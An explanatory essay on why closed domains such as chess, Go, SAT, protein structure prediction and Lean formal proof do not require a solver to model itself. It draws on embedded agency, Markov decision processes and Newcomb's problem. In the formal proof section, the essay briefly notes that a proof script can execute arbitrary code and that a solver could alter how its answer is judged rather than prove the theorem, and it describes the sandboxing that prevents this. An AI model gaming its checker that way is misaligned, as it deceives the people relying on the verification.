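# Problems that do not contain their solver: chess, Go, SAT, protein folding and formal proof

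## What it means for a solver to be absent from its problem

Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) defines a chess position by five facts: where each piece stands, which side has the move, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which affects castling), what the last move was (which affects one special pawn capture), and how many moves have passed since the last pawn move or capture (which affects a drawing rule). None of these facts concerns the machine that will choose the move. Its speed, method and past results are not needed to work out which moves are legal or who wins with best play.

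Several other problems that computers handle well also do not contain their solver. They include the board game Go; SAT, the task of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false; protein structure prediction, the task of working out the shape a chain of amino acids folds into; and formal proof, where a program looks for a derivation that a mechanical checker will accept. Walking a robot across a room is different, because the robot's own weight and balance help determine what happens next.

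### Solver, state, policy

The *solver* is the running program that produces an answer or a move, including its search, its memory and its learned parameters. The *problem state* is everything that, together with the solver's output, determines what happens next and how the result is scored. In the textbook definition from *State Spaces* (Poole and Mackworth, 2023), a state contains all the information needed to predict the effects of an action and to tell whether the goal holds. An *action* is whatever the solver can submit, such as a move or a finished proof. The *transition rule* takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The solver's *policy* is its full rule for choosing outputs, including what it would do in situations that never arise.

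Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, has a standard notation for this. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook, Sutton and Barto write the transition rule as p(s′, r | s, a), the probability of the next state s′ and reward r given the current state s and action a. They write the policy as π(a | s), the probability of choosing a in state s. π does not appear in p, so two programs with different policies that make the same move in the same position face the same probabilities for the next state and reward. One of Shannon's sample strategies always plays the first move on a numbered list of legal moves. It plays very badly, but the rules apply to its moves as they do to a grandmaster's.

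The notation still allows a problem's state to include facts about the solver. In Sutton and Barto's example of a robot that collects soda cans, the whole state is whether the robot's battery charge is high or low. If the robot searches on a low battery, the battery may run flat, and then someone has to rescue the robot and it receives a reward of −3. Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, which usually includes its motors and sensors. They even allow a state such as being unsure where an object is.

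Whether the solver is absent depends on the problem, and people can misjudge it. Poole and Mackworth describe a delivery robot whose state lists its location and its parcels but omits its battery level, which they say implies that the battery is irrelevant. That is true on a short round, but on a long one the battery runs out and the robot stops.

Three features are supposed to explain why chess and similar problems can leave the solver out. First, the rules are fixed. Second, the solver doesn't change the task by computing (*computation feedback*, for example when time runs on while the program searches) or by giving an answer that alters the fact it was about (*output feedback*). Third, no other agent responds to the solver itself, such as its code or known habits, though a chess opponent does respond to its moves. A *closed domain* is a problem class with fixed rules in which the solver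 affects the outcome only through the answers or moves it submits.

### Alexei and Emmy

The best-known illustration of the contrast is in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of what theories of rational action leave out. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can treat the game as a function from button presses to pixels and look for the presses that score best. He does not have to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Her choice of action is itself a fact about that world, so it is not obvious what it means for her to compare the action she will take with those she won't.

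Demski and Garrabrant give embedded agents like Emmy four properties:

- they have no well-defined input and output channels;
- they are smaller than their environment;
- they can reason about themselves and improve themselves;
- they consist of the same kind of parts as the environment.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes Emmy's situation. The agent is an automaton that the environment simulates within a finite part of its own state, so overwriting that part destroys the agent. In chess, no part of the board contains the program that is playing, so changing the board cannot overwrite the program.

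Like Alexei, a chess program interacts with its game only through input and output channels, but it cannot hold the entire game in mind or always know what follows from what, as he can. Shannon estimated that a complete analysis from the opening position would run through 10^120 variations, and that a machine examining one per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Real programs are outside the game but unable to think it through, a combination that neither character represents.

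Demski and Garrabrant also warn against treating their four properties as separate categories. For example, an agent can improve itself because it has parts, and an environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, leaving no clearly defined channel between the two. Emmy differs from Alexei in all four properties at once, so comparing them does not show which difference forces her to think about herself.

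### Four things a self-model can be about

A solver has a *self-model* if it chooses outputs using a representation of its own policy, its computation, its knowledge and errors, or its physical existence. In practice, a solver can represent some of these four without the others.

A model of the *policy* represents what the solver would do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory around agents that predict their own actions along with their observations. The paper's reason is that other agents form beliefs about the agent, and it has to take those beliefs into account to predict what they will do. A SAT formula contains no other agents, so this reason does not apply to a SAT solver.

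A solver that knows how its environment works does not thereby have a model of itself. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which the environment hides a single bit. One action resets the bit by a fair coin toss, the other leaves it alone, and a noisy reading follows each action. Predicting the readings under every possible sequence of actions takes infinitely many distinct states, because longer and longer runs of leaving the bit alone keep producing new estimates of it. The controller attached to this environment has three memory states and never leaves the bit alone more than twice in a row. A complete model of the controller is therefore tiny even though a complete model of its environment is infinite, and a solver could have either model without the other.

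A model of the *computation* represents the process inside the solver. In a chess program, this could be as simple as an estimate of how long the current search will take. For language models, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter test for reports about internal states. The report must be accurate, and the language model must have registered the state internally before describing it, rather than inferring it from its own earlier output. A language model that correctly describes itself as a transformer, the usual architecture of such systems, may only be repeating its training data. The same paper finds that self-reports are often inaccurate.

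A model of *knowledge and errors* represents what the solver knows and how likely it is to be wrong. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) summarizes a 2022 finding by Kadavath and colleagues that larger language models are well calibrated when they evaluate their own answers, meaning their confidence roughly matches how often they are right. But a system can also contain information about its errors that its self-assessment does not reflect. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) cites an experiment with classifiers that read a language model's internal states at the words of its answer. For one model on one set of questions, the classifier scored 0.85 on a standard measure of telling right answers from wrong ones, against 0.74 when the researchers asked the model itself. This is why the definition above includes the phrase "used in choosing outputs". Information counts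 as a self-model if it affects the output, even if the model cannot report it, but not if only an outside classifier uses it.

A model of *physical existence* represents the solver as a thing in the world, with a body, hardware or a power supply. Robots are the clearest cases. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes how Bongard and colleagues had a robot infer the shape of its own body from moving and sensing, then use the result to recover when its structure changed. The robot didn't need to estimate how often its beliefs were wrong, and a language model doesn't need to represent the server it runs on to hedge a doubtful answer. Whether a solver needs a self-model is therefore four separate questions, and a change to the problem may change the answer to one from no to yes while the other three remain no.

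### Playing White is not a self-model

There is an obvious objection: a chess program surely does represent itself, since its search is full of moves marked as its own. Shannon's scheme shows what these marks amount to. The program scores positions with a function f that is high when White stands well. White picks the move that makes f largest, on the assumption that Black will give the reply that makes f smallest:

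max over White's moves of [ min over Black's replies of f(resulting position) ]

In his example, White has three possible moves. Black's best replies reduce their scores to +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. Repeating this procedure to the end of the game with exact scores gives the *minimax value*, the best result a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does.

"White" here names a *player role* that belongs to the game. If a different program takes over as White halfway through, the position, White's options and the minimax value stay the same. One program can also play both sides.

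White's later moves in a deeper search can be read as predictions of what the program will do, but they are not very good ones. A search two moves deep for each side chooses White's second move by looking only at that move and Black's reply. When the game reaches that position, the program searches again at full depth and may well play something else. The later move in the tree is the one that looks best for White with less lookahead, regardless of who is playing White.

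*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* makes the same distinction formally. Its basic world model has seven entries: the sets of environment states, observations, internal states and actions, and three maps, which give observations from environment states, internal states from observations, and the effects of actions on the environment. The agent's own decision function appears only as an eighth entry, in a construction called "Cartesian World Model plus Self". The model used in an ordinary chess search includes the set of actions but not the decision function.

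Some definitions are wider. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2019) calls a system self-unaware if its world model does not specially flag the system itself, any part of it, or any of its consequences. A traditional reinforcement learning agent counts as self-aware on this definition because it has a special concept of "its own actions". Taken literally, the definition would also make a chess search self-aware. Yet in the discussion under Byrnes's post, a chess program is considered harmless because its planning runs entirely through "Algorithm Land", the realm of variables and functions, and never through the physical world. The wide definition suits Byrnes's purpose, which is to keep a system from planning around its own effects on people. But it doesn't help explain how chess differs from the can-collecting robot, because if a concept of "my move"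 is enough for a self-model, every game-playing program has one. From here on, "self-model" has the narrower meaning, which excludes the player role.

### Unnecessary is weaker than useless

Calling a self-model unnecessary for a correct answer means that the problem state alone determines which answers are correct, and that some solver without a self-model could give one. Shannon describes such a solver for chess, a dictionary that lists the correct move for every possible position. Looking up a move doesn't involve any model of the program's tendencies, uncertainty or hardware. The dictionary would need roughly 10^43 entries, so nobody will ever build it, but that doesn't affect whether a self-model is necessary.

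A solver that is absent from its problem can still benefit from a model of itself. A program that cannot examine everything has to decide where to look, and its own past choices are a good guide. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes a technique that runs an expensive tree search, trains a model to imitate the resulting policy, and uses that model to narrow the next search. Self-AIXI, a theoretical agent, goes further and replaces planning entirely with a model of its own policy and a model of its environment. The imitating model seems to be both a representation of the solver and a part of it. It saves work but does not change the correct answer.

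A self-model can also prevent an agent from evaluating its options. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent choosing between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill. Suppose the agent is certain, from knowledge of its own workings, that it will not take the ten. To evaluate the ten by ordinary conditional probability, it must divide the probability that it takes the ten and some result follows by the probability that it takes the ten. Both are zero, and 0/0 is undefined. Alexei doesn't have this problem because he has no beliefs about which button he will press.

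The distinction matters in practice because some proposals for safer AI would confine capable systems to closed domains, either by building an oracle of the kind Byrnes describes or by training a system only on science and mathematics. The strength of such a proposal depends on how well it explains which feature of the domain makes a self-model unnecessary, and whether a system might acquire one anyway because it helps.

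We can find that feature by starting with a closed domain and changing one thing at a time. The rules might vary, the clock might run while the program thinks, the program's answer might alter the fact in question, its opponent might have read its code, or part of the board might be hidden. After each change, we ask whether a solver with no self-model could still answer correctly and, if not, which of the four kinds it is missing.

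## What the problem state contains in the five domains

In each of the five domains, some facts determine which answer is right, and the program keeps its own records as it searches for that answer. The facts and the records are easiest to tell apart in SAT and formal proof, and hardest in protein folding, because it is a physical process and nobody wrote its rules.

### Chess and Go

A chess diagram shows where the pieces stand but omits several of Shannon's five facts. One of these is the last move, which matters because of the *en passant* rule. If a pawn has just advanced two squares, an enemy pawn beside it may capture it as though it had advanced only one. Forsyth-Edwards Notation, which most players probably know according to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), records a position in one line and holds essentially the same information as Shannon's five facts.

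A full state must also include which positions have occurred and how often, because a third occurrence of the same position makes the game a draw. Suppose White is winning and considers a move that returns to an earlier position. The move only wastes time if that position has occurred once before, but it draws the game if the position has occurred twice, even though the board looks the same in both cases.

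In Go, the state contains the positions of the stones, the side to move, and whether the last move was a pass, since two passes in a row end the game. It also needs some history, because players may not recreate certain earlier positions. Some rule sets forbid only an immediate return to the previous position, while others forbid a return to any earlier one, and under those the state includes the record of the whole game.

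AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, received nearly all of this. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the input to its neural network as a stack of planes, each a grid the size of the board. For chess, each of the last eight positions takes 14 planes: six for the current player's piece types, six for the opponent's, and two for how often the position has occurred. Seven more planes give the current player's colour, the total number of moves, the four castling rights, and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. The Go input has two planes of stones for each of the last eight positions and one plane for the current player's colour.

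chess: 14 × 8 + 7 = 119 planes

Go: 2 × 8 + 1 = 17 planes

No plane marks en passant, but the network can infer it from the two latest positions, which show that a pawn has just moved two squares from its starting square. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) also describes a 21-plane input that covers only the current position. That input is identical for two positions that differ only in whether en passant is available.

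The total number of moves is part of the state in Silver and colleagues' training games, although the ordinary rules of chess don't use it. They stopped games that passed a maximum length and scored them as draws, so a winning position close to the limit may no longer be winnable.

None of the 119 planes describes AlphaZero. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A search then plays out continuations, 800 per move during training, and counts how often it has tried each move. In training, AlphaZero picks its move at random in proportion to those counts, and in matches it picks the move with the highest count. The counts, the search tree and the network's parameters belong to the solver.

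The counts record the program's own computation and help choose the move, so they could be considered a very thin self-model. Erasing them halfway through a search would force the program to search again, but it would not change the position or its best move. Stockfish, the chess program that AlphaZero played in a 100-game match, worked on the same problem but kept different records. It examined about 70 million positions per second to AlphaZero's 80,000, and it passed minimax scores up its search tree, while AlphaZero averaged its evaluations.

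In chess and Go, the output is a move. AlphaZero's chess network has 8 × 8 × 73 = 4,672 possible outputs. Each of the 64 starting squares has 56 moves in straight or diagonal lines, eight knight moves and nine ways to promote a pawn to something other than a queen. Its Go network has 19 × 19 + 1 = 362 possible outputs, one for each point and one for passing. The program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero.

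The rules determine the result of a game, which AlphaZero records as −1, 0 or +1. Whether a single move was right depends on the minimax value, which is unknown for most positions. Silver and colleagues report only a belief that chess is a draw with best play. For endgames, however, Stockfish can consult tables that give the best move in every position with up to six pieces, and in some with seven. Programs compiled these tables by working backwards from finished games. The tables are a small part of Shannon's imaginary dictionary, and they give perfect moves without a self-model.

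At the start of 2026, Stockfish was the strongest chess engine, and its closest rival was Leela Chess Zero, an open project built on AlphaZero's design. KataGo was the strongest openly available Go program.

### SAT

A SAT problem is a formula, usually in *conjunctive normal form*, which is a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause contains variables or their negations, at least one of which must be true. The problem is NP-complete, as *Actin* (2007) notes. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed assignment satisfies the formula, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds a satisfying assignment for every formula that has one.

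Take four variables and four clauses, where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or":

- C1: ¬a ∨ b
- C2: ¬c ∨ d
- C3: ¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d
- C4: c ∨ d

These four lines are the whole problem. Most modern solvers attack such a formula by *conflict-driven clause learning*, or CDCL. The solver guesses a value, follows the consequences, and turns each contradiction it meets into a new clause. One run could go like this:

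1. The solver guesses that a is true. C1 then forces b to be true.
2. It guesses that c is true. C2 forces d to be true.
3. Now b, c and d are all true, so every alternative in C3 fails. This is a conflict.
4. The solver looks for the cause. C2 forced the value of d, so it combines C2 with C3. One contains d and the other ¬d, and dropping that pair leaves the new clause ¬b ∨ ¬c. Logicians call this step *resolution*.
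5. The solver adds the new clause and takes back its second guess. Since b is still true, the new clause forces c to be false, and C4 then forces d to be true. All four clauses hold.

The conflict in steps 3 and 4 follows an example in *On Enumerating Short Projected Models* (2021). The solver stops combining clauses at ¬b ∨ ¬c because only one variable in it, c, received its value after the latest guess. Once the solver withdraws that guess, the clause forces c to take the opposite value. *Too much information* (2022) calls this stopping rule the most popular among modern solvers.

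The learned clause ¬b ∨ ¬c follows from the formula alone, so it was a consequence of the problem before any solver started work. If b and c were both true, C2 would require d to be true and C3 would require it to be false. This argument uses no guess about a or any other variable. *Learning for Dynamic subsumption* (2009) states the general rule that a learned clause follows from the clauses used to derive it.

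The *assignment trail*, the ordered list of values the solver has guessed or derived, does not have this status. It records where the search has got to, and at the moment of conflict it wrongly listed a, b, c and d as all true.

*Activity scores* also belong to the solver. A family of methods known as VSIDS uses them to choose the variable for the next guess. *Understanding VSIDS Branching Heuristics in Conflict-Driven Clause-Learning SAT Solvers* (2015) explains that every variable typically starts at 0, gains a point for taking part in a conflict, and loses some of its score as the search goes on. The solver guesses the unassigned variable with the highest score. In the run above, the version in *An Exponential Separation between Deterministic CDCL and DPLL Solvers* (2026) would raise the scores of b and c, the variables in the learned clause. The version that also counts variables removed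 during the analysis would raise the score of d as well. The formula contains no activity scores against which either version could be checked.

At the start, all the scores are tied. MiniSat, a widely used solver that *Actin* describes, breaks ties at random, so a second run of a similar program on the same formula might begin by guessing that c is true. C2 then forces d to be true, C3 forces b to be false, and C1 forces a to be false. All four clauses hold, and the solver has met no conflict, learned nothing and left every score at 0. The two runs end with different assignments:

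| | a | b | c | d | Conflicts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | true | true | false | true | 1 | satisfiable |
| Second run | false | false | true | true | 0 | satisfiable |

Both assignments are correct, and both satisfy ¬b ∨ ¬c, although the second solver never derived that clause. Every correct solver must return the same verdict because a satisfying assignment either exists or does not.

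A learned clause therefore belongs partly to the problem, because the formula implies it, and partly to the solver, which controls whether to keep it. The full title of *Too much information* says that CDCL solvers "need to forget" learned clauses. They can do so safely because deleting a consequence of the formula cannot change whether the formula is satisfiable, though losing a useful clause or score may make a solver much slower.

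The judging does not rely on trust in the solver either. SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* requires solvers in the main track of the annual contest to give a certificate with either verdict. The certificate for "satisfiable" is an assignment, which anyone can substitute into the formula, and the certificate for "unsatisfiable" is a proof. If the example had two more clauses, one requiring b and one requiring c, a proof could list ¬b ∨ ¬c and then a contradiction, and a checker would confirm that each line follows. SAT Competition's *Output Format* (2026) lists the checkers, several of which have been formally proved correct. The contest also ranks solvers by speed and stops them after 5,000 seconds. A solver that runs out of time gives no verdict, but the formula is still either satisfiable or unsatisfiable.

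In the 2026 contest, a combination of the programs Satsuma and Kissat won the main track with 276 formulas solved, and a version of Mallob won the 32-core track with 300, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) by SAtRes, Mallob's own research group. Mallob solved 301 on 800 cores with a fifth of the time.

### Protein structure

The input to the prediction problem is the order of the amino acids in the protein's chain. The case for treating this as enough comes from experiments by the biochemist Christian Anfinsen and his colleagues in the 1950s and 1960s. They unfolded ribonuclease, an enzyme of 124 amino acids, with chemicals that also broke the four sulphur bridges holding it in shape. When they removed the chemicals, the enzyme folded up and worked again. The eight amino acids that form the bridges can pair off in 105 ways, and the chain had formed the right pairs without outside instructions.

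*Anfinsen's hypothesis* is that the sequence fixes the structure. More exactly, a protein's normal shape is the one with the lowest free energy, a quantity that molecules at constant temperature and pressure tend to reduce. If G is the free energy of a shape x, then

structure = the x that minimizes G(x; sequence, surroundings)

Anfinsen's claim was about a protein in its normal surroundings, including the temperature, acidity and other substances present. Stating the problem as a sequence alone assumes that these conditions are normal and that the protein has one clear energy minimum.

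The assumption that a sequence determines a single shape holds for many proteins, but not all. Lymphotactin, a human signalling protein, moves between two quite different folds, and temperature and salt shift the balance. One part of the bacterial protein RfaH changes from a bundle of helices to a barrel of strands when it separates from the rest of the protein. Disordered proteins have no single stable shape. For proteins like these, either the sequence alone doesn't fully specify the problem, or the correct answer is a set of shapes.

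DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence. AlphaFold 3 extends this to several molecules together, including DNA and small drug-like compounds. Neither program simulates the chain as it folds. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* explains that AlphaFold lines up similar sequences from different organisms and draws on their evolutionary relationships. For example, if two amino acids tend to change together across many species, they may touch in the folded protein.

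The related sequences help the solver, but they play no part in how the protein folds. A larger database may improve the prediction, but it does not change the correct structure. The program's learned parameters, its rejected candidates and AlphaFold's confidence scores are also part of the solver, not the problem state.

No checker can verify a predicted structure, so the field relies on experiment. The main test is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, held every two years since 1994. Its organizers find laboratories that are about to determine a structure and release the sequence while the structure is still secret. Research groups submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental result. CASP (2026) bars assessors from competing in the parts they judge.

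For single proteins, a traditional measure is GDT_TS. The assessors lay the predicted chain over the experimental one and count the percentage of amino acids that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.) The score is the average:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

A prediction with percentages of 50, 75, 90 and 97 would score 78. The formula uses two sets of positions and no information about the program that produced one of them.

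The 2026 round, CASP17, also shows how a problem state can be incomplete. Many proteins work as complexes of several chains, and the number of copies of each chain affects the shape. The organizers first released targets without those numbers, so solvers had to guess them, and then released the complexes again with the numbers. CASP17 also included targets with two or more known shapes, for which a single structure would be only part of the answer.

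Single proteins have become much easier to predict than complexes. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* calls the folding of single domains, the compact units within a protein, "nearly solved", because predictors missed no folds in the 2024 round. Shape changes induced by partner chains were still difficult to predict. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classes more than 30% of targets as highly challenging, and each group predicted only about a quarter of those correctly.

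Most groups in 2024 built on versions of AlphaFold. A Chinese system called EnsembleFold runs several predictors and selects among their results. 毛 and 杨 (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, reported for the Xinhua news agency that EnsembleFold took first place in several CASP17 categories, including single chains and complexes overall. Their report was based on information from one of the team's own institutions.

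### Formal proof

In a formal proof problem, the solver receives a goal and a list of hypotheses it may use, along with a fixed logic and a library of earlier theorems. In Lean, a programming language for writing and checking proofs, a very small problem looks like this:

```
h₁ : p → q
h₂ : p
⊢ q
```

The first hypothesis, h₁, is that p implies q, the second, h₂, is that p holds, and the goal on the last line is to prove q. The answer is `h₁ h₂`, which applies the first hypothesis to the second. To check it, Lean looks up h₁, which turns a proof of p into a proof of q, and h₂, which is a proof of p. The combination therefore proves q, which matches the goal. The reverse order, `h₂ h₁`, fails because h₂ is not an implication and cannot be applied to anything.

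Larger proofs repeat such steps thousands or millions of times, so people and programs rarely write them all out. They write a script of higher-level commands, which Lean expands into the full derivation. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, calls the script the proof document and the derivation the proof object. Lean's *kernel*, a small program that applies the rules of the logic, checks the proof object. The kernel receives no record of the failed attempts behind the proof and no information about its author.

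The *de Bruijn criterion* requires that a small, independent program be able to check a system's proofs. Other proof assistants follow the older LCF design, in which only a few trusted functions can create a theorem, so they need not store a proof object to check later. A mistake in the trusted code can undermine either design. Naskrecki's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes the aim as concentrating trust in code and rules small enough to inspect.

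In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's language model Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof ran to about 17 million lines of Lean. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that Lean's kernel checked all 175,187 files, and that nanoda, a separately written kernel, checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend. Both kernels accepted the proof, and the only assumptions they found were Lean's three standard axioms.

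Nobody had to understand the argument for these checks to work. Even Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers rests on thirteen statements that it does not fully prove. A few days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten version of the proof that was far shorter, at about 76,000 lines, and had identical theorems. Six kernels accepted it.

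A kernel cannot check whether the formal goal matches what people meant. If someone formalized the Riemann hypothesis incorrectly, a valid proof would establish the wrong theorem. So people have to read the statement, and a tool called comparator then confirms that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement. The Lean organizations did both in this case, and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them certifying the statement as well as the proof.

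Kernels can also contain mistakes, so a solver's proof can be accepted even though it is invalid. According to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, one supposed proof got past both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda through two unrelated bugs. This is a reason to run several up-to-date kernels.

Claude's part in the Riemann proof is the most prominent result of 2026, though Alpöge says he steered the research. In May of that year, according to a timeline published by Lean, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus autonomously proved nine problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

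### How well the three features fit

The table shows how each of the five domains compares with the three features that are supposed to keep the solver out of the problem state. It leaves out time limits, which contests add to the underlying problems.

| Domain | Fixed rules | No feedback from the solver into the task | No other agents reacting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Yes, apart from the moves it plays | **Poor fit:** an opponent answers every move |
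| Go | Yes, once the players choose a rule set | Yes, apart from the moves it plays | **Poor fit:** an opponent answers every move |
| SAT | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protein structure | **Poor fit:** the laws of physics are fixed, but the sequence may not settle the shape | Yes: predicting a shape does not refold the protein | Yes: partner molecules affect the shape, but they are not agents |
| Formal proof | Yes, given the logic and axioms | Yes, if the proof reaches the checker as inert data | Yes |

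Only SAT fits without qualification. Formal proof needs a condition because a Lean file is also a program. Lean's reference manual warns that commands in a proof script can perform arbitrary actions, and that a malicious file could compromise the computer checking it. Comparator guards against this by building the proof in an isolated environment, exporting it as plain data and giving only that data to the kernel. Without a precaution like this, a solver could change how its answer is judged instead of proving the theorem.

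Chess and Go are poor fits only if the third feature rules out opponents that respond to moves. The minimax value accounts for those responses, and the state descriptions of both games contain nothing about the solver.

In protein folding, the sequence is sometimes not enough to determine the structure, which can also depend on the temperature, the acidity, the number of copies of the protein or the partner molecules. A predictor may need all of these facts to get the structure right, but none of them is about the predictor itself.

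## A formal test for whether the solver is part of the problem, and what it says about fixed rules

For chess or SAT, we can reasonably check that the solver is absent by going through the rules and asking what each fact is about. With a less familiar task, it is easy to overlook something, so a mathematical test is useful. The test replaces the solver with a different one that would submit exactly the same outputs. If the result can change, the problem depends on something about the solver besides its outputs.

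### The policy as an input

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, supply the definitions for such a test. On each turn, the solver receives a percept x, which is a reward together with an observation, and responds with an action y. An *ordinary environment* is a function μ that takes the history so far and returns the next percept:

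next percept = μ(x₁y₁ … xₙyₙ)

An *extended environment* has one more input, the solver's policy π:

next percept = μ(π, x₁y₁ … xₙyₙ)

An extended environment receives the solver's policy, π, as an input, so it can compute what the solver would do in situations that have not come up. In an ordinary obstacle course, spikes might appear when a runner steps on a button. An extended course can have no button and still make spikes appear if the runner would have stepped on one. An environment is *policy-dependent* when π affects how it behaves.

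An ordinary environment cannot get the same information by letting the solver play one line, rewinding, and trying another. As Alexander and colleagues point out, rewinding the environment does not rewind the solver, which still remembers the first line and may act differently on the second because of it.

The test compares two solvers that differ only in situations they never reach. A history is *possible* for a solver if every action in it is the one the solver would have taken at that point. Two solvers are *traditionally equivalent* if they choose the same action after every history that is possible for them. Such solvers always receive the same percepts and rewards in an ordinary environment, but may receive different ones in an extended environment.

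For example, suppose one solver chooses a regardless of what it has done before. A second solver also opens with a and keeps choosing it, but would choose b again if it had opened with b, which it never does. Now suppose an extended environment first computes what the solver would do after opening with b, then gives a reward of 1 if the answer is a and 0 otherwise. The first solver gets 1 and the second gets 0, although both submit the same outputs.

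Some solvers choose at random, so they may submit the same action by luck. For them, we can ask whether the probabilities p(s′, r | s, a) stay the same for every policy π.

Chess passes the test as long as the opponent responds only to moves. If two programs differ only in how they would play positions that neither would ever allow, they will play the same games and get the same results. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) call a model *dualistic* if the environment has no information about the agent except its actions. They consider such a model accurate for programs that play chess and Go.

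### Why optimal values leave the solver out

The standard model of an ordinary environment is the Markov decision process, which describes a task by the transition probabilities p(s′, r | s, a). The *optimal value* V*(s) is the most reward that any solver can expect from state s onward. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V*(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γV*(s′) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states s′ and rewards r. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent with γ = 0 as myopic because it maximizes only the immediate reward.

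The right-hand side contains the available actions, the transition rule, the rewards, the discount factor and the optimal values of the next states, but not π. The maximum runs over every action, including those this solver would never pick, and V*(s′) is the value under the best possible play from s′ onward.

Suppose a solver in state A can stop and receive 4, or receive nothing now and continue to state B. In B, it chooses between 10 and nothing, and the game ends. With γ = 0.9:

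V*(B) = max(10, 0) = 10

V*(A) = max(4, 0.9 × 10) = 9

Continuing is therefore optimal, and we can work this out without knowing who is playing. The value of a particular policy is a different quantity:

Vπ(s) = Σ π(a | s) Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γVπ(s′) ]

The first sum runs over actions. Vπ measures how well a particular solver will do, so it varies between solvers. Vπ matters to a fallible solver that expects to choose badly in B, but it does not change V*. Standard dynamic programming, which calculates each state's value from the values of later states, can find an optimal policy without using Vπ for the solver that will eventually play. The programs that compiled chess endgame tables worked in much the same way.

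### Newcomb's problem

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, change the model by one ingredient. In a *Newcomblike decision process*, transitions and rewards depend on the state, the action and the policy:

next state = T(s, a, π)

reward = R(s, a, s′, π)

Both may involve chance. The name comes from a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. They can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted they would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

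Bell and colleagues use smaller payoffs, 5 for the transparent box and 10 for a full opaque one. The solver one-boxes with probability p, and the predictor, which knows the policy, fills the opaque box with probability p. One-boxing then pays 10p on average, and two-boxing pays 10p + 5. Weighting each by how often the solver chooses it gives the solver's expected reward:

p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

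| Probability of one-boxing | Average when one-boxing | Average when two-boxing | Solver's overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

In every row, two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing, but the average payoff rises with p, so the best policy is to always one-box. Bell and colleagues note that the Bellman equation fails here. The equation requires the best policy to earn as much as the highest-paying action under that policy, but the policy earns 10 and the action is worth 15. A solver that changed its policy to collect the 15 would also change the probability that the box is full.

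The problem fails the test for the same reason. Solvers with p = 1 and p = 0.5 may both happen to one-box today, but the first is sure to find 10 in the box and the second has an even chance.

People disagree about which choice is rational. Causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes, recommends two-boxing because the choice cannot affect what is already in the box. Evidential decision theory, which also counts what the action indicates about the world, recommends one-boxing. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey of philosophers with 931 responses, in which 31.4% favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing. This dispute does not arise in a Markov decision process, because an optimal policy consists of actions that are each optimal in their state. In Newcomb's problem, the best action for a given policy can differ from the action chosen by the best policy, meaning the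 one with the highest expected reward, as Bell and colleagues use the term.

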